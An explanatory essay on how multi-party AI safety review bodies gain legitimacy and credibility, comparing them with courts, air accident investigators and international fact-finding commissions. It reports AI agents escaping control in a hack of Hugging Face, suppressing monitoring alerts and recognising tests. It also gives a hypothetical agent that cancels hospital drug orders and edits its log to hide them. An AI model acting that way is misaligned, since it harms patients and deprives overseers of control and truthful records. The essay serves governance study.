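# Legitimacy and credibility of multi-party AI safety review bodies

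## What these review bodies are and whose trust they need

A multi-party AI safety review body is an organisation that examines the safety of AI systems, or of the companies that build them, and draws its members, funding or mandate from more than one kind of group, usually AI companies, governments, independent experts and civil society groups. These bodies focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Reviewers may test a model before its release, read a developer's internal safety documents, interview its staff, or compare what a company has promised with what it does. Few can force a developer to act on their findings, as a court could, so they depend on other people accepting their role and believing what they report.

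Proposals for such bodies differ in who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and what they produce. The output may be a report of what the reviewers found, a rating of a developer or model, a recommendation about what someone should do next, or a binding decision.

| Kind of body | Who appoints the reviewers | Who pays | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator working by agreement with a developer | The developer picks the evaluator, which picks its own staff | The developer, or the evaluator from other funds | Report |
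| Industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members | A board with seats for member companies, usually under a public regulator | Member companies, through a levy | Rating, with penalties for breaches |
| Public authority with licensed evaluators | A government appoints the authority, which licenses the evaluators | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Rating or certificate |
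| International panel of experts | States, often by nomination | States | Report, sometimes with recommendations |
| Standing board with binding powers | The founding parties, under a charter | The founding parties, or an endowment | Decision on a case |

Real arrangements mix these types. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or examines safety practices. One that works with a single developer is a borderline case under the definition, because the developer supplies the access and the mandate, while the evaluator supplies the people and sometimes the money. The table includes these evaluators because most current outside testing takes this form.

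The question became pressing in 2026 because developers started promising outside review before anyone had settled how it should work. After a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, including the July break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would work more with outside evaluators. Six companies then signed the voluntary White House Accord in September, pledging to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. Evaluators told the American broadcaster NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that no common standards govern how they work with the companies they assess or what goes into their reports. The public will therefore have little basis for judging the many safety reports it is about to receive. NPR also found no law that requires third-party evaluation; the EU's AI Act only recommends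 it.

### Accepting the reviewer and believing the report

People tend to confuse two kinds of trust, legitimacy and credibility. Legitimacy is the standing that leads people to accept a body's role and procedures, even when they dislike a result. Credibility is the degree to which a body's findings give outsiders reason to change their minds about the facts. A developer that fails a review might complain that the testers misread the biology, but still delay the release because the review followed rules the company had agreed to. That developer grants the reviewers legitimacy but very little credibility. The reverse happens when a hobbyist posts convincing proof of a flaw in a model. People believe the flaw is real but don't think the hobbyist has any standing to decide what happens next.

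*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a much-cited article on organisations, distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a developer backs a review body because clean reports help the developer sell to banks. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the body is and does. A civil society group might support it, for example, because it gives affected people a seat. Cognitive legitimacy exists when an organisation is so familiar or easy to understand that people take it for granted; for example, few investors ask why a listed company has a financial auditor.

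A new AI review body cannot gain that last kind of legitimacy for some years. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, describes four conditions an organisation can be in. It is accepted when nobody has recently questioned it, proper when someone has examined and approved it, debated when stakeholders actively disagree about it, and illegitimate when they think it should change radically or close. A food company can be in two of these conditions at once, because shoppers accept it without question while state inspectors keep checking whether it is proper. The founders of an AI review body can at best aim for "proper", which means accepting continued scrutiny.

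Deephouse and colleagues also describe an argument by Haack and others that the general public judges transnational schemes largely by feeling, and extends to them its feelings about affiliated organisations. If that holds for AI, signing up every large developer could lower a review body's standing among people who distrust large developers, even if its procedures are fair. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI bodies.

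The discussion so far concerns what people think of a body, not whether they are right. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane draw this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which discusses institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it does have that right. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply whether or not they like the particular rule. A review body needs a developer that has just received a bad result to have a similar reason to comply.

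They reject three simple tests of legitimacy. The consent of all states is not enough, because many states are themselves illegitimate and cannot confer legitimacy. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, so its consent is not very voluntary. Voters also have little influence over international officials, because they act on them only through their governments. Global democracy fails because there is no global public to run it.

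Buchanan and Keohane's own standard presumptively requires the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive criteria. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would provide significantly more. Institutional integrity means that its conduct does not diverge grossly from its own procedures and goals. As an example of a breach of integrity, they cite Randall Stone's research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A review body would fail in the same way if it gave its largest funder extra weeks to produce a document but gave a start-up none. In their view, the more of these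 criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane suggest watching how the institution responds to requests for it. If a seller won't let a buyer take a used car to an independent mechanic, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with the car. Similarly, an institution that persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane are also wary of the word "accountable", because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. Accountability requires standards, information and someone able to impose a penalty for failure. The World Bank has long been accountable in this sense to its biggest donors, and an evaluator whose access depends on a developer's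 goodwill is highly accountable to that developer.

Their standard applies only partly to a panel that just publishes reports. They had in mind institutions that issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them. Such a panel claims no right to rule, so it probably needs less consent than they ask for. Their demand for information still applies in full, because information is all the panel produces.

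### What a clean report is worth

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argues that expert information is more likely to influence decisions when the people producing it raise its credibility, legitimacy and salience together. Scientists have paid attention to credibility for longer, and have often assumed that an audience will listen if the science is sound, which the paper disputes. Information is salient when it is relevant to a choice somebody actually faces and arrives while they face it, so an AI evaluation that arrives a month after the release has little salience.

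The longer working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, gives examples of bodies that had one quality and lacked another. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change focused on credibility, using peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries soon asked why so few of their own scientists were there. Cash and colleagues infer from cases like these, and from their own research on water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts, that each quality has a threshold below which the other two do not help. They do not claim to know where the thresholds lie.

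Credibility in their sense is a perception, and perceptions can be wrong. A little arithmetic gives the word a harder meaning. Suppose an outsider thinks that a system is 20% likely to be unsafe, and picture 100 such systems, 80 safe and 20 unsafe. A lax reviewer clears 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. That makes 76 plus 18, or 94 clean reports, and 18 of the 94 concern unsafe systems. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

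P(unsafe | clean) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.19

A clean report from the lax reviewer is nearly worthless, because it lowers the outsider's estimate that the system is unsafe only from 20% to about 19%. A strict reviewer also clears 95% of the safe systems but only 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, 20 of them unsafe, the strict reviewer would clear 76 safe ones and 4 unsafe ones, so a clean report lowers the estimate to 5%. An adverse report raises the estimate from 20% to 33% if it comes from the lax reviewer, and to 80% if it comes from the strict one.

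In practice, the outsider does not know which reviewer wrote the report. If each is equally likely, a clean report lowers the 20% only to about 13%. The strict reviewer's report therefore loses roughly half its effect, because readers cannot tell it from a lax one. This is the used-car problem again, with the strict reviewer in the position of the good car's seller.

The result in the example depends on the share of unsafe systems that a reviewer clears, and bias is only one of the things that can raise that share. Another is too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Models may also recognise that they are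 being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, whom NPR quotes, warns that they are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them where they believe nobody is watching. Even a reviewer with no conflict of interest could clear many systems that should fail if it had only four days and the model recognised the test.

Readers almost never see the clearance rates, so they rely on substitutes. Cash and colleagues say that people judge credibility "by proxy", based on who took part, whether interests seemed to drive the process, and whether the organisation has been right before. A track record is probably the best of these proxies because it bears directly on the numbers in the example, but a new body doesn't have one.

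### Developers, states and the public

Different people interpret these proxies differently. For example, having a former laboratory researcher on the panel reassures a developer that the panel is competent, but may make a campaigner worry that it isn't independent.

A developer under review wants confidentiality because it gives outsiders access to unreleased models, security arrangements and research that its rivals would pay for. It wants competence because failing a safe system delays a release needlessly, and even the strict reviewer in the example fails 4 safe systems out of 80. It also has reason to insist on equal treatment. If only one company submits to hard testing, only its faults come to light, and its rivals look safer because they have shown less.

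Governments want a voice, security and freedom from foreign control. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that an international standard is legitimate only if the relevant countries endorse it, and she links endorsement to having a part in making it. She rates the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a like-minded group that includes the United States, the EU and Japan, high on expertise and low on legitimacy. She rates a globally inclusive forum low on expertise and high on legitimacy, and a grouping built around the United States and China high on expertise and middling on legitimacy. These are one analyst's judgements, not measurements, and they concern writing standards rather than reviewing companies, but the trade-off between expertise and legitimacy probably applies to review as well. A model that is good at finding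 software vulnerabilities also has military uses, so a government may object to foreign reviewers handling it or a foreign-run board deciding when it is released.

The public wants independence, openness and consequences. Independence is already a concern. In September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, and that neither firm's press release addressed the conflict. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. As for consequences, Buchanan and Keohane count sanctions as part of accountability, and a report that changes nothing does not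 impose any.

Most members of the public will never read an evaluation. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups read them on the public's behalf, which Buchanan and Keohane consider important. When many outside groups each hold some of the information, insiders cannot predict what someone will piece together or when, so they have a reason to behave well. This requires a steady supply of published detail, which is what developers and security services least want to provide.

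Several of these wants conflict. For example, it is hard to find reviewers who are both competent and independent. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated to NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist with a background in nuclear work, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Barring everyone with such ties would please a suspicious public, but the remaining panel might clear unsafe systems because it would not know where to look for problems.

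While review is voluntary, there is also a tension between consequences and access, because the more a bad finding can hurt a developer, the less reason it has to give reviewers access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms, which is why he wants the law to require evaluations and say how extensive they must be. A legal duty would remove the developer's option of refusing, but it would also involve the state and raise the question of which country's government should have that role.

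Giving many states a say is hard to reconcile with speed and expertise, but there may be a way to do it. Cash and colleagues describe how the US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups of stakeholders, who helped set the agenda, and then turned to a smaller group of experts for the analysis. An AI body could let governments and civil society choose the questions and leave the testing to specialists. It is less clear whether states would accept this when the results might hold back one of their own companies.

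The conflict between confidentiality and openness looks like the hardest of these. Buchanan and Keohane argue for a strong presumption of transparency, which an institution may rebut in particular cases, because deeper public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness. That seems right for trade rules or development loans. But they were not writing about documents that might show a reader how to get past a model's safeguards against helping to build a biological weapon, and later discussion cannot undo the harm of releasing those. A review body will therefore sometimes have good reason to withhold the evidence that its work was sound, and outsiders will not be able to tell from its silence whether the review was good or bad.

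## How a review body differs from a court

Judges also handle evidence that the public cannot see, but they have powers that most reviewers lack. A judge can order a company to hand over documents, let the other side's lawyers read them under a duty of secrecy, and punish anyone who disobeys. These powers come with an adjudicative mandate, which is legal authority to decide a dispute between parties and impose a binding result. Meta's Oversight Board comes close to having such a mandate when it overrules the company on whether a post should stay up, but its power rests on a charter that Meta agreed to.

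The table compares an ordinary civil court with the commonest sort of review body, which works by agreement and publishes reports.

| Feature | Civil court | Review body without an adjudicative mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Constitution and statute | Contract, charter or treaty, sometimes statute |
| Who may bring a matter | Someone with a legal claim, or a public official | Anyone the charter names, often the reviewers themselves |
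| Parties | Claimant and defendant | No opposing sides; the developer takes part as a source of information |
| Power to compel evidence | Judge can order documents and testimony | Usually none beyond what the developer has agreed to give |
| Burden and standard of proof | Claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not | Set by the charter; the developer may have to show that its system is safe |
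| Right of reply | Full defence, with questioning of witnesses | Comments on a draft |
| Result | Binding judgment | Findings and recommendations |
| Appeal | Higher court | Usually none, though reviewers may reopen a case on new evidence |

A court can order a defendant to pay money or stop a business practice, so the defendant has strong rights, including the right to question witnesses and to appeal. A developer that can only comment on a review body's draft report has much weaker protection, which seems fair while the report has no direct legal effect. If the body's founders later want to add penalties, they will also have to add rights of defence, which will make reviews slower and more expensive.

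### Why courts wait and reviewers needn't

Judges don't choose which subjects they rule on. The US Constitution lets federal judges decide only actual cases and controversies, and the Supreme Court reads this limit strictly. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups sued because they expected the government to intercept their calls with people abroad. The court ruled five to four that they could not sue because they had not shown that the interception was "certainly impending".

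Courts have good reasons to wait for a case. A judge who announced in March that a certain kind of AI agent was unsafe could hardly give its maker a fair hearing in October. People with something at stake also tend to bring better evidence than people with a general worry. So a court loses no credibility by staying silent about AI until someone sues. A review body that knew of a danger and kept quiet until somebody got hurt, however, would have failed at its main job. Reviewers can examine a model before its release, ask what would happen if a thief copied it, and warn of a kind of accident that has never happened. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a finding about the past, and reviewers who repeatedly warn of disasters that never come will lose credibility, even if each warning was reasonable.

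The standard of proof pushes in the same direction. A claimant who persuades a civil court that a system is 20% likely to be unsafe has not shown that it is more likely unsafe than safe, and on that standard loses. Reviewers can instead set their threshold by what each mistake would cost. Suppose that a delay would cost $10 million and that an unsafe release would cause $500 million of harm, which the delay would prevent. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, delay is the cheaper choice when

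p × $500 million > $10 million

which means whenever p is above 2%. The strict reviewer in the earlier example still left a 5% chance of danger after a clean report, so on these figures even that system should wait. Nobody knows the real costs this precisely, and developers would not put up for long with reviewers who held back nearly everything. But the sum explains how reviewers can reasonably recommend a delay on evidence that would lose in court.

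A judge can restrict future conduct through an injunction, and weighs the harm to each side when deciding on a temporary one, but claimants usually still build their case on something that has already happened. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), that group and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They worry about what AI agents may do next, but their evidence includes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private claimants under this California law must also have lost money or property, a requirement that a review body's charter need not include. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation may meet this requirement by counting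 staff time it diverted to fighting the practice.

### Facts without a verdict

Diplomats at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference tried to separate finding facts from judging them. They created the international commission of inquiry for disputes in which two states disagreed about what had happened. The states would set up a commission by special agreement, which listed the facts in question and the commissioners' powers. Romania and other Balkan states objected to a compulsory version, fearing that great powers would use it to interfere in their affairs. So the conference only recommended the procedure, and only for disputes that involved neither "honour nor vital interests".

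A second conference in 1907 added detailed rules. Both sides have a right to a hearing, but their lawyers may question witnesses only through the president of the commission. Each state promises to supply evidence "as fully as they may think possible", which gives it wide discretion. The commissioners deliberate in private, decide by majority and read their report aloud at a public sitting. A member who disagrees may refuse to sign, but the report is still valid. Article 35 limits the report to a statement of facts. The report is not an award (an arbitrator's binding decision), and the two states remain free to decide what to do about it.

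The first real test came between the two conferences. On the night of 21 October 1904, Russia's Baltic Fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan, and its officers had heard rumours of Japanese torpedo boats in the area. Near the Dogger Bank they mistook trawlers from Hull for the enemy and opened fire. They killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a boat, and many people in Britain wanted war.

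With French help, the two governments agreed in November on a commission of five admirals. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each appointed one, and these four chose an Austro-Hungarian as the fifth. Britain and Russia went beyond the Hague text by asking the admirals who was responsible and how much blame anyone deserved. The commission sat in Paris and reported in late February 1905, about four months after the shooting.

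All five admirals agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that no torpedo boats had been present and that the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, had not been justified in opening fire. The Russian member dissented, holding that suspicious vessels had provoked the shooting. The admirals added that their findings did not discredit Rozhestvensky's military qualities or humanity. Both governments accepted the report. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation, Rozhestvensky kept his command, and the two countries did not go to war.

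Russia had reasons to avoid war apart from the commission. It was already losing one war, and it had expressed regret and promised compensation before the admirals met. The inquiry probably gave tempers four months to cool and gave both governments a respectable reason to do what they already preferred. The membership helped, because neither side could outvote the other without persuading an outsider. States have used this kind of commission only a handful of times since, which suggests that they seldom want an independent account of the facts when they can't predict the findings.

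### How air accident investigators work

Aviation turned this sort of inquiry into a routine. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13 the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. They work in roughly this order:

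1. The state where the accident happened opens an investigation and notifies the states of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer.
2. Each of those states may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer.
3. Investigators secure the wreckage and the flight recorders, interview witnesses and run tests. They send the other states a preliminary report within 30 days.
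4. They write a draft of the final report. The other states have 60 days to comment, and the investigators either change the draft or attach the comments if the state wants them to.
5. They publish the final report, within 12 months if they can, with safety recommendations.
6. An authority that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, has only about 400 staff and cannot employ a specialist on every aircraft. It therefore runs what it calls the party system. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, takes part by right. The board invites others, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, if their products or people were involved and they can send someone with technical knowledge. NTSB investigators lead groups on subjects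 such as the engines or the crew's performance, and the parties' engineers help each group gather facts. The parties may then propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

The board does not let a party send a lawyer, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Bereaved families receive briefings but have no part in the technical work. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars anyone from using any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages. In practice, the bar covers the report with the board's conclusions, while courts admit the investigators' separate factual reports. A family's lawyer can therefore show a jury the state of a valve but not the board's opinion that the valve caused the crash.

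These rules are meant to encourage candour. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, explain that investigators want to learn what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again, and that people tell them more when the answers will not lead to punishment. Safety teams in airlines and hospitals often follow the same rule, and do not pass what they hear to line managers or disciplinary hearings. Blame is also a poor guide to causes. Investigators commonly picture an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. They look for every hole, including those that nobody had a duty to close, whereas a court looks for a defendant who breached a duty.

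Some evidence suggests that people talk more under these conditions. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports and began removing the names. People who report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty. The scheme has since received more than two million reports. It protects individuals, though, and a company facing a huge lawsuit might still withhold information.

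RAND, an American research institute, examined that problem at the board's request. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues pointed out that the companies most likely to become parties to an investigation are also the most likely defendants in the lawsuits that follow. A finding about a valve can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars even if no jury hears it, because it affects what claimants will accept in a settlement. The manufacturer therefore has a motive to direct attention elsewhere, and its engineers see the evidence long before the families' lawyers do. RAND wanted to keep the system but recommended that the board rely less on the parties and bring in more experts from universities and government laboratories.

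Defenders of the system reply that nobody knows an aircraft as well as its maker, and that a manufacturer's engineer who spots a fault at the crash site can have other airlines warned the same day. They also argue that the parties check each other's claims. After USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing argued that the evidence did not prove a rudder fault and suggested the pilots were to blame, while the pilots' union argued for a malfunction. After four and a half years, the board concluded that a valve had jammed and the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way to the pilots' command. The union and the airline had their own engineers and good reasons to contest Boeing's account. When an AI system misbehaves inside its developer's network, there may be no other party with the expertise and motive to contest the developer's account, so RAND's criticism probably applies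 more strongly to AI than to aviation.

### Aviation as a model for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed in 2016 that independent experts should analyse algorithm failures after the event, much as the NTSB does with crashes. Winfield and colleagues developed a version for social robots. They imagine a grandmother who collapses at home while her care robot wanders about and fails to call for help. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot failed. Their draft framework would give such robots something like an aircraft's flight recorder and set out how investigators should proceed. They planned to test it on staged accidents.

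Frontier developers already keep detailed logs, so the harder problem is that the company under investigation owns them. The more useful lesson from aviation and medicine may be about investigating small events. Winfield and colleagues note that staff in England's National Health Service report over 2 million safety incidents a year, of which around 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death, so at least 97% are less serious. Airlines and hospitals investigate hundreds or thousands of minor failures and near misses themselves, often within days or weeks. Almost none of these would reach a court, because nobody has lost enough to sue.

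Aviation's rule that the country where an accident happens leads the investigation would be harder to copy. A crash site is in one country, or at least in a known stretch of sea. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal. Australian investigators would lead if the accident counted as happening where the damage was, and the Americans would lead if it counted as happening where the agent was running. The other country would send a representative. Governments would have to agree on which location counts before an incident, because afterwards each would have an obvious preference.

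### Naming the culprit separately

Sometimes people need to know who was responsible as well as what happened. In Syria, separate teams did these two jobs. In 2014, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. The mission had no mandate to identify who had used them. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations did that from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.

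In June 2018 the treaty's members voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible, and a new Investigation and Identification Team started work the following year. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the team stressed that it was not a court. A year later the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

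Bashar al-Assad's government had let the Fact-Finding Mission into Syria, sometimes after a delay, but refused to admit the identification team. This fits the candour argument, although a guilty government has reasons to keep out any investigator. Separating the two teams did not protect the fact-finders from criticism either. Russia disputed their report on the 2018 attack at Douma even though they had named nobody, perhaps because readers could easily work out who could have carried it out. If AI reviewers write that "the model copied its own weights to an outside server", their report will likewise implicate one company, whether or not they mention fault.

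### One incident by both routes

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to order drugs. A frontier developer supplies the model, and a software firm built the ordering tool around it. A manager tells the agent to clear a backlog. The agent cancels 400 orders it wrongly classed as duplicates, then edits its own log to hide the cancellations. Three hospitals run out of a chemotherapy drug, and 40 patients wait nine days for treatment. Months earlier, an engineer at the developer had seen a test version of the model alter a log and written two paragraphs about it in an internal channel.

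In court, the hospital group sues both firms. Its lawyers have to show that one of the firms probably broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, they ask for the developer's internal messages. The developer's lawyers contest the request and produce the engineer's note after 14 months, under an order that keeps it from the public. The engineer testifies with a lawyer beside her and answers only what the other side asks. The developer then pays $6 million, and the hospital group agrees not to discuss the case, so other hospitals with the same tool learn nothing from it. A trial would have taken longer, but it might have put the note on the public record and shown other developers what the law requires of them.

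Now suppose a review body works under rules copied from the NTSB. Within two days its reviewers ask all three organisations to preserve their records, and each sends technical staff. The engineer explains her note in the first week, because the reviewers cannot discipline her and nobody can use their conclusions in a damages suit. They run the agent 200 times on a copy of the ordering system, and it edits its log in 11 of those runs. They also find that the developer never tested for log editing in tools of this kind, that the software firm let the agent write to its own log, and that the hospitals had switched off the alert for cancelled orders. Four months later they publish these findings and recommend that no agent be able to change its own log. The software firm fixes its tool within a week. The developer disputes the finding about its tests and changes nothing, and the patients receive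 no money.

The hospital group could use both routes, since its lawyers could still demand the original logs and the note. The review would also work if an alert pharmacist had restored the orders in time. There would then be no loss and probably no lawsuit, but the agent would be just as dangerous. The review route depends on legal protection, and AI evaluators in the United States have nothing equivalent to 49 U.S.C. 1154(b). Without it, the developer's lawyers would want to be present when the engineer talked.

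### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

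Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. An aviation investigator would hesitate to read much into the number, because OpenAI may be careless or may look harder for such cases than its rivals do. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many tests each company ran and how it counted cases.

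The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total far higher. The orders about testing probably matter more to OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on the claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory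 has identified.

Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, as the Alabama Attorney General (2026) did in August with a subpoena to OpenAI about the July incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026).

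Reviewers whom OpenAI invited seem to be getting more information than Bonta. The company had already let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the July attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the week of the suit, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised to give these evaluators whatever source code, training data, saved model versions and conversations with its engineers each assessment requires. If both accounts are accurate, an invited evaluator may see more than an attorney general with a subpoena. But Bonta is opposing OpenAI in court, and OpenAI's account is its own announcement. Bonta can also ask a judge to force the company to comply, while an evaluator that doesn't get what OpenAI promised can do little except complain or leave.

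These agreements are weak evidence that lawsuits leave developers as open as before. OpenAI had promised independent assessments in the White House Accord in September, before California sued, so it might have signed the agreements anyway. The lawsuit also gives its lawyers a reason to be nervous about disclosure. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own safety findings against it, including its disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and a research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. He would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published neither. A claimant's lawyers may also be able to obtain and quote whatever an evaluator writes down.

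*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that when American companies investigate data breaches, their lawyers often direct the investigation so that its results stay confidential in later lawsuits. Some lawyers tell the technical experts not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations. The company's own engineers may then never receive a full explanation of what went wrong. AI developers face similar incentives after an incident, and some of the same law firms will presumably advise them.

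Secrecy also carries legal risk, since Bonta uses OpenAI's alleged stonewalling as part of his case. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened than anyone has had so far. Myrow, who covers technology lawsuits, adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Litigation may therefore make a developer more willing to let in reviewers who will vouch for it, but less willing to let them write freely.

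Legislators could give AI reviews the protection that NTSB reports have. Copying 1154(b) word for word probably would not cover a case like California's, because that rule applies to suits for damages and Bonta is asking for orders, penalties and profits. Broader protection would encourage candour, but it would also stop an attorney general from relying on the best available analysis of a dangerous practice. The NTSB's compromise, which protects the conclusions and leaves the facts open to everyone, looks like the better starting point. Claimants would have to pay their own experts to interpret the facts, a minor expense for a state but a significant one for a small charity.

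### Whether findings without force change anything

Candour may achieve little if a developer can read the report and carry on as before. The record of non-binding recommendations in other fields is mixed. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but by its own count recipients adopt about 80% of them. After the USAir crash, the FAA eventually required a redesigned rudder system across the Boeing 737 fleet. In 1970, the board began asking for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal, but railways resisted the cost for decades. Congress made the systems compulsory only in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth in California killed 25 people.

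In both of those cases the findings took effect when someone with legal power acted on them. The FAA could act quickly because it already had authority over aircraft design and a duty to answer the board. The admirals' findings on the Dogger Bank incident needed no enforcement, but only because Russia wanted to settle. In Syria, fact-finders repeatedly confirmed the use of sarin and chlorine while the war went on, and the treaty's members penalised the government only after another team had named it as responsible. A report seldom moves an unwilling party by itself, as the sceptic says, but it can give a regulator or legislature new grounds to act, though they may take as long as 38 years to use them.

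American AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA, so there may be nobody with both the power and the duty to respond to a critical review. Some draft US laws would fill the gap by sending the decision to a judge. A judge has the power but will usually lack the technical knowledge, so courts and review bodies can help each other. Ho thinks a court might order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Someone would then have to check inside the company whether the new monitoring worked. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on diesel emissions tests, its 2017 plea agreement with the US government required it to accept an outside monitor for three years. The monitor could investigate and make recommendations, and Volkswagen had to take him seriously because a court could enforce the agreement.

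## The case for a body funded by the industry

Checking a developer's monitoring from the inside requires knowing how such monitoring works, and most people with that knowledge work for AI developers. The developers also control much of the computing power needed for large-scale testing. Supporters of an industry-funded review body conclude that the companies should supply the expertise and computing power, and pay for the rest. Their usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from their firms.

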